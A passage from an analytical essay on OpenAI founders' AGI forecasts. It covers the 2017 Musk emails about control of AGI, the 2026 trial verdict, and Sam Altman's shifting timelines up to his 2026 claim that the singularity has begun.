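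A defender of the marketing theory can reply that a new laboratory and an established company need different messages. Alarm was certainly useful to OpenAI in 2015, since Musk supported it largely because he feared AI. But the founders also acted on their fears when doing so put their funding at risk. In September 2017, during talks about turning OpenAI into a company, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough and would stop funding them until they committed to stay. If they had regarded AGI as a slogan, they would have had little reason to risk losing their main donor over who would control it.

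The trial that made many of these emails public didn't settle the question of motive. According to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), the jury sided with OpenAI on 18 May 2026 after less than two hours. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk knew about and supported the plans for a for-profit arm, and that he sued too late. Judging by the emails, uncertainty is enough to explain the missing dates up to 2016. After that, the founders had at least rough dates in mind, and how much they said about them depended on their audience.

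### Altman's later dates

In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", in a post quoted by TIME. That June, he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started", that systems able to work out new insights would "likely" arrive in 2026, and that robots able to do tasks in the real world "may" arrive in 2027. He had never indicated his confidence in each prediction like this in the founding years.

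Altman's best-known date from 2025 is less definite than it looks. In September he told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 there were no "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do". The remark gives a deadline and implies a high probability, perhaps 90 per cent, but the event is loosely defined, since chess programs had for decades been doing things people can't do. Fortune turned the remark into a prediction that AI would surpass human intelligence by 2030, which is a much bigger claim.

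In OpenAI's *Ten years*, Altman called superintelligence "almost certain" by December 2035. That is firmer than his 2015 estimate, which gave superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) less than an even chance of arriving by March 2035. If "almost certain" means 95 per cent, his odds rose from below even to 19 to 1. Superintelligence, meaning a machine far beyond people in nearly every field, would also count as SMI, so the two forecasts can be compared directly.

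"We are now, like, in the singularity," Altman said on a podcast by July 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. "This is the moment." In *The Merge* (2017), he had suggested that people were dropping the word "singularity" because it implies a single moment, when the change would probably be gradual. In 2025 he still thought it would happen "bit by bit". Jackson would want to see AI setting its own goals and sustaining itself before using the word. Altman named no such test, so his claim that the singularity has arrived is harder to check than his forecast for 2035.
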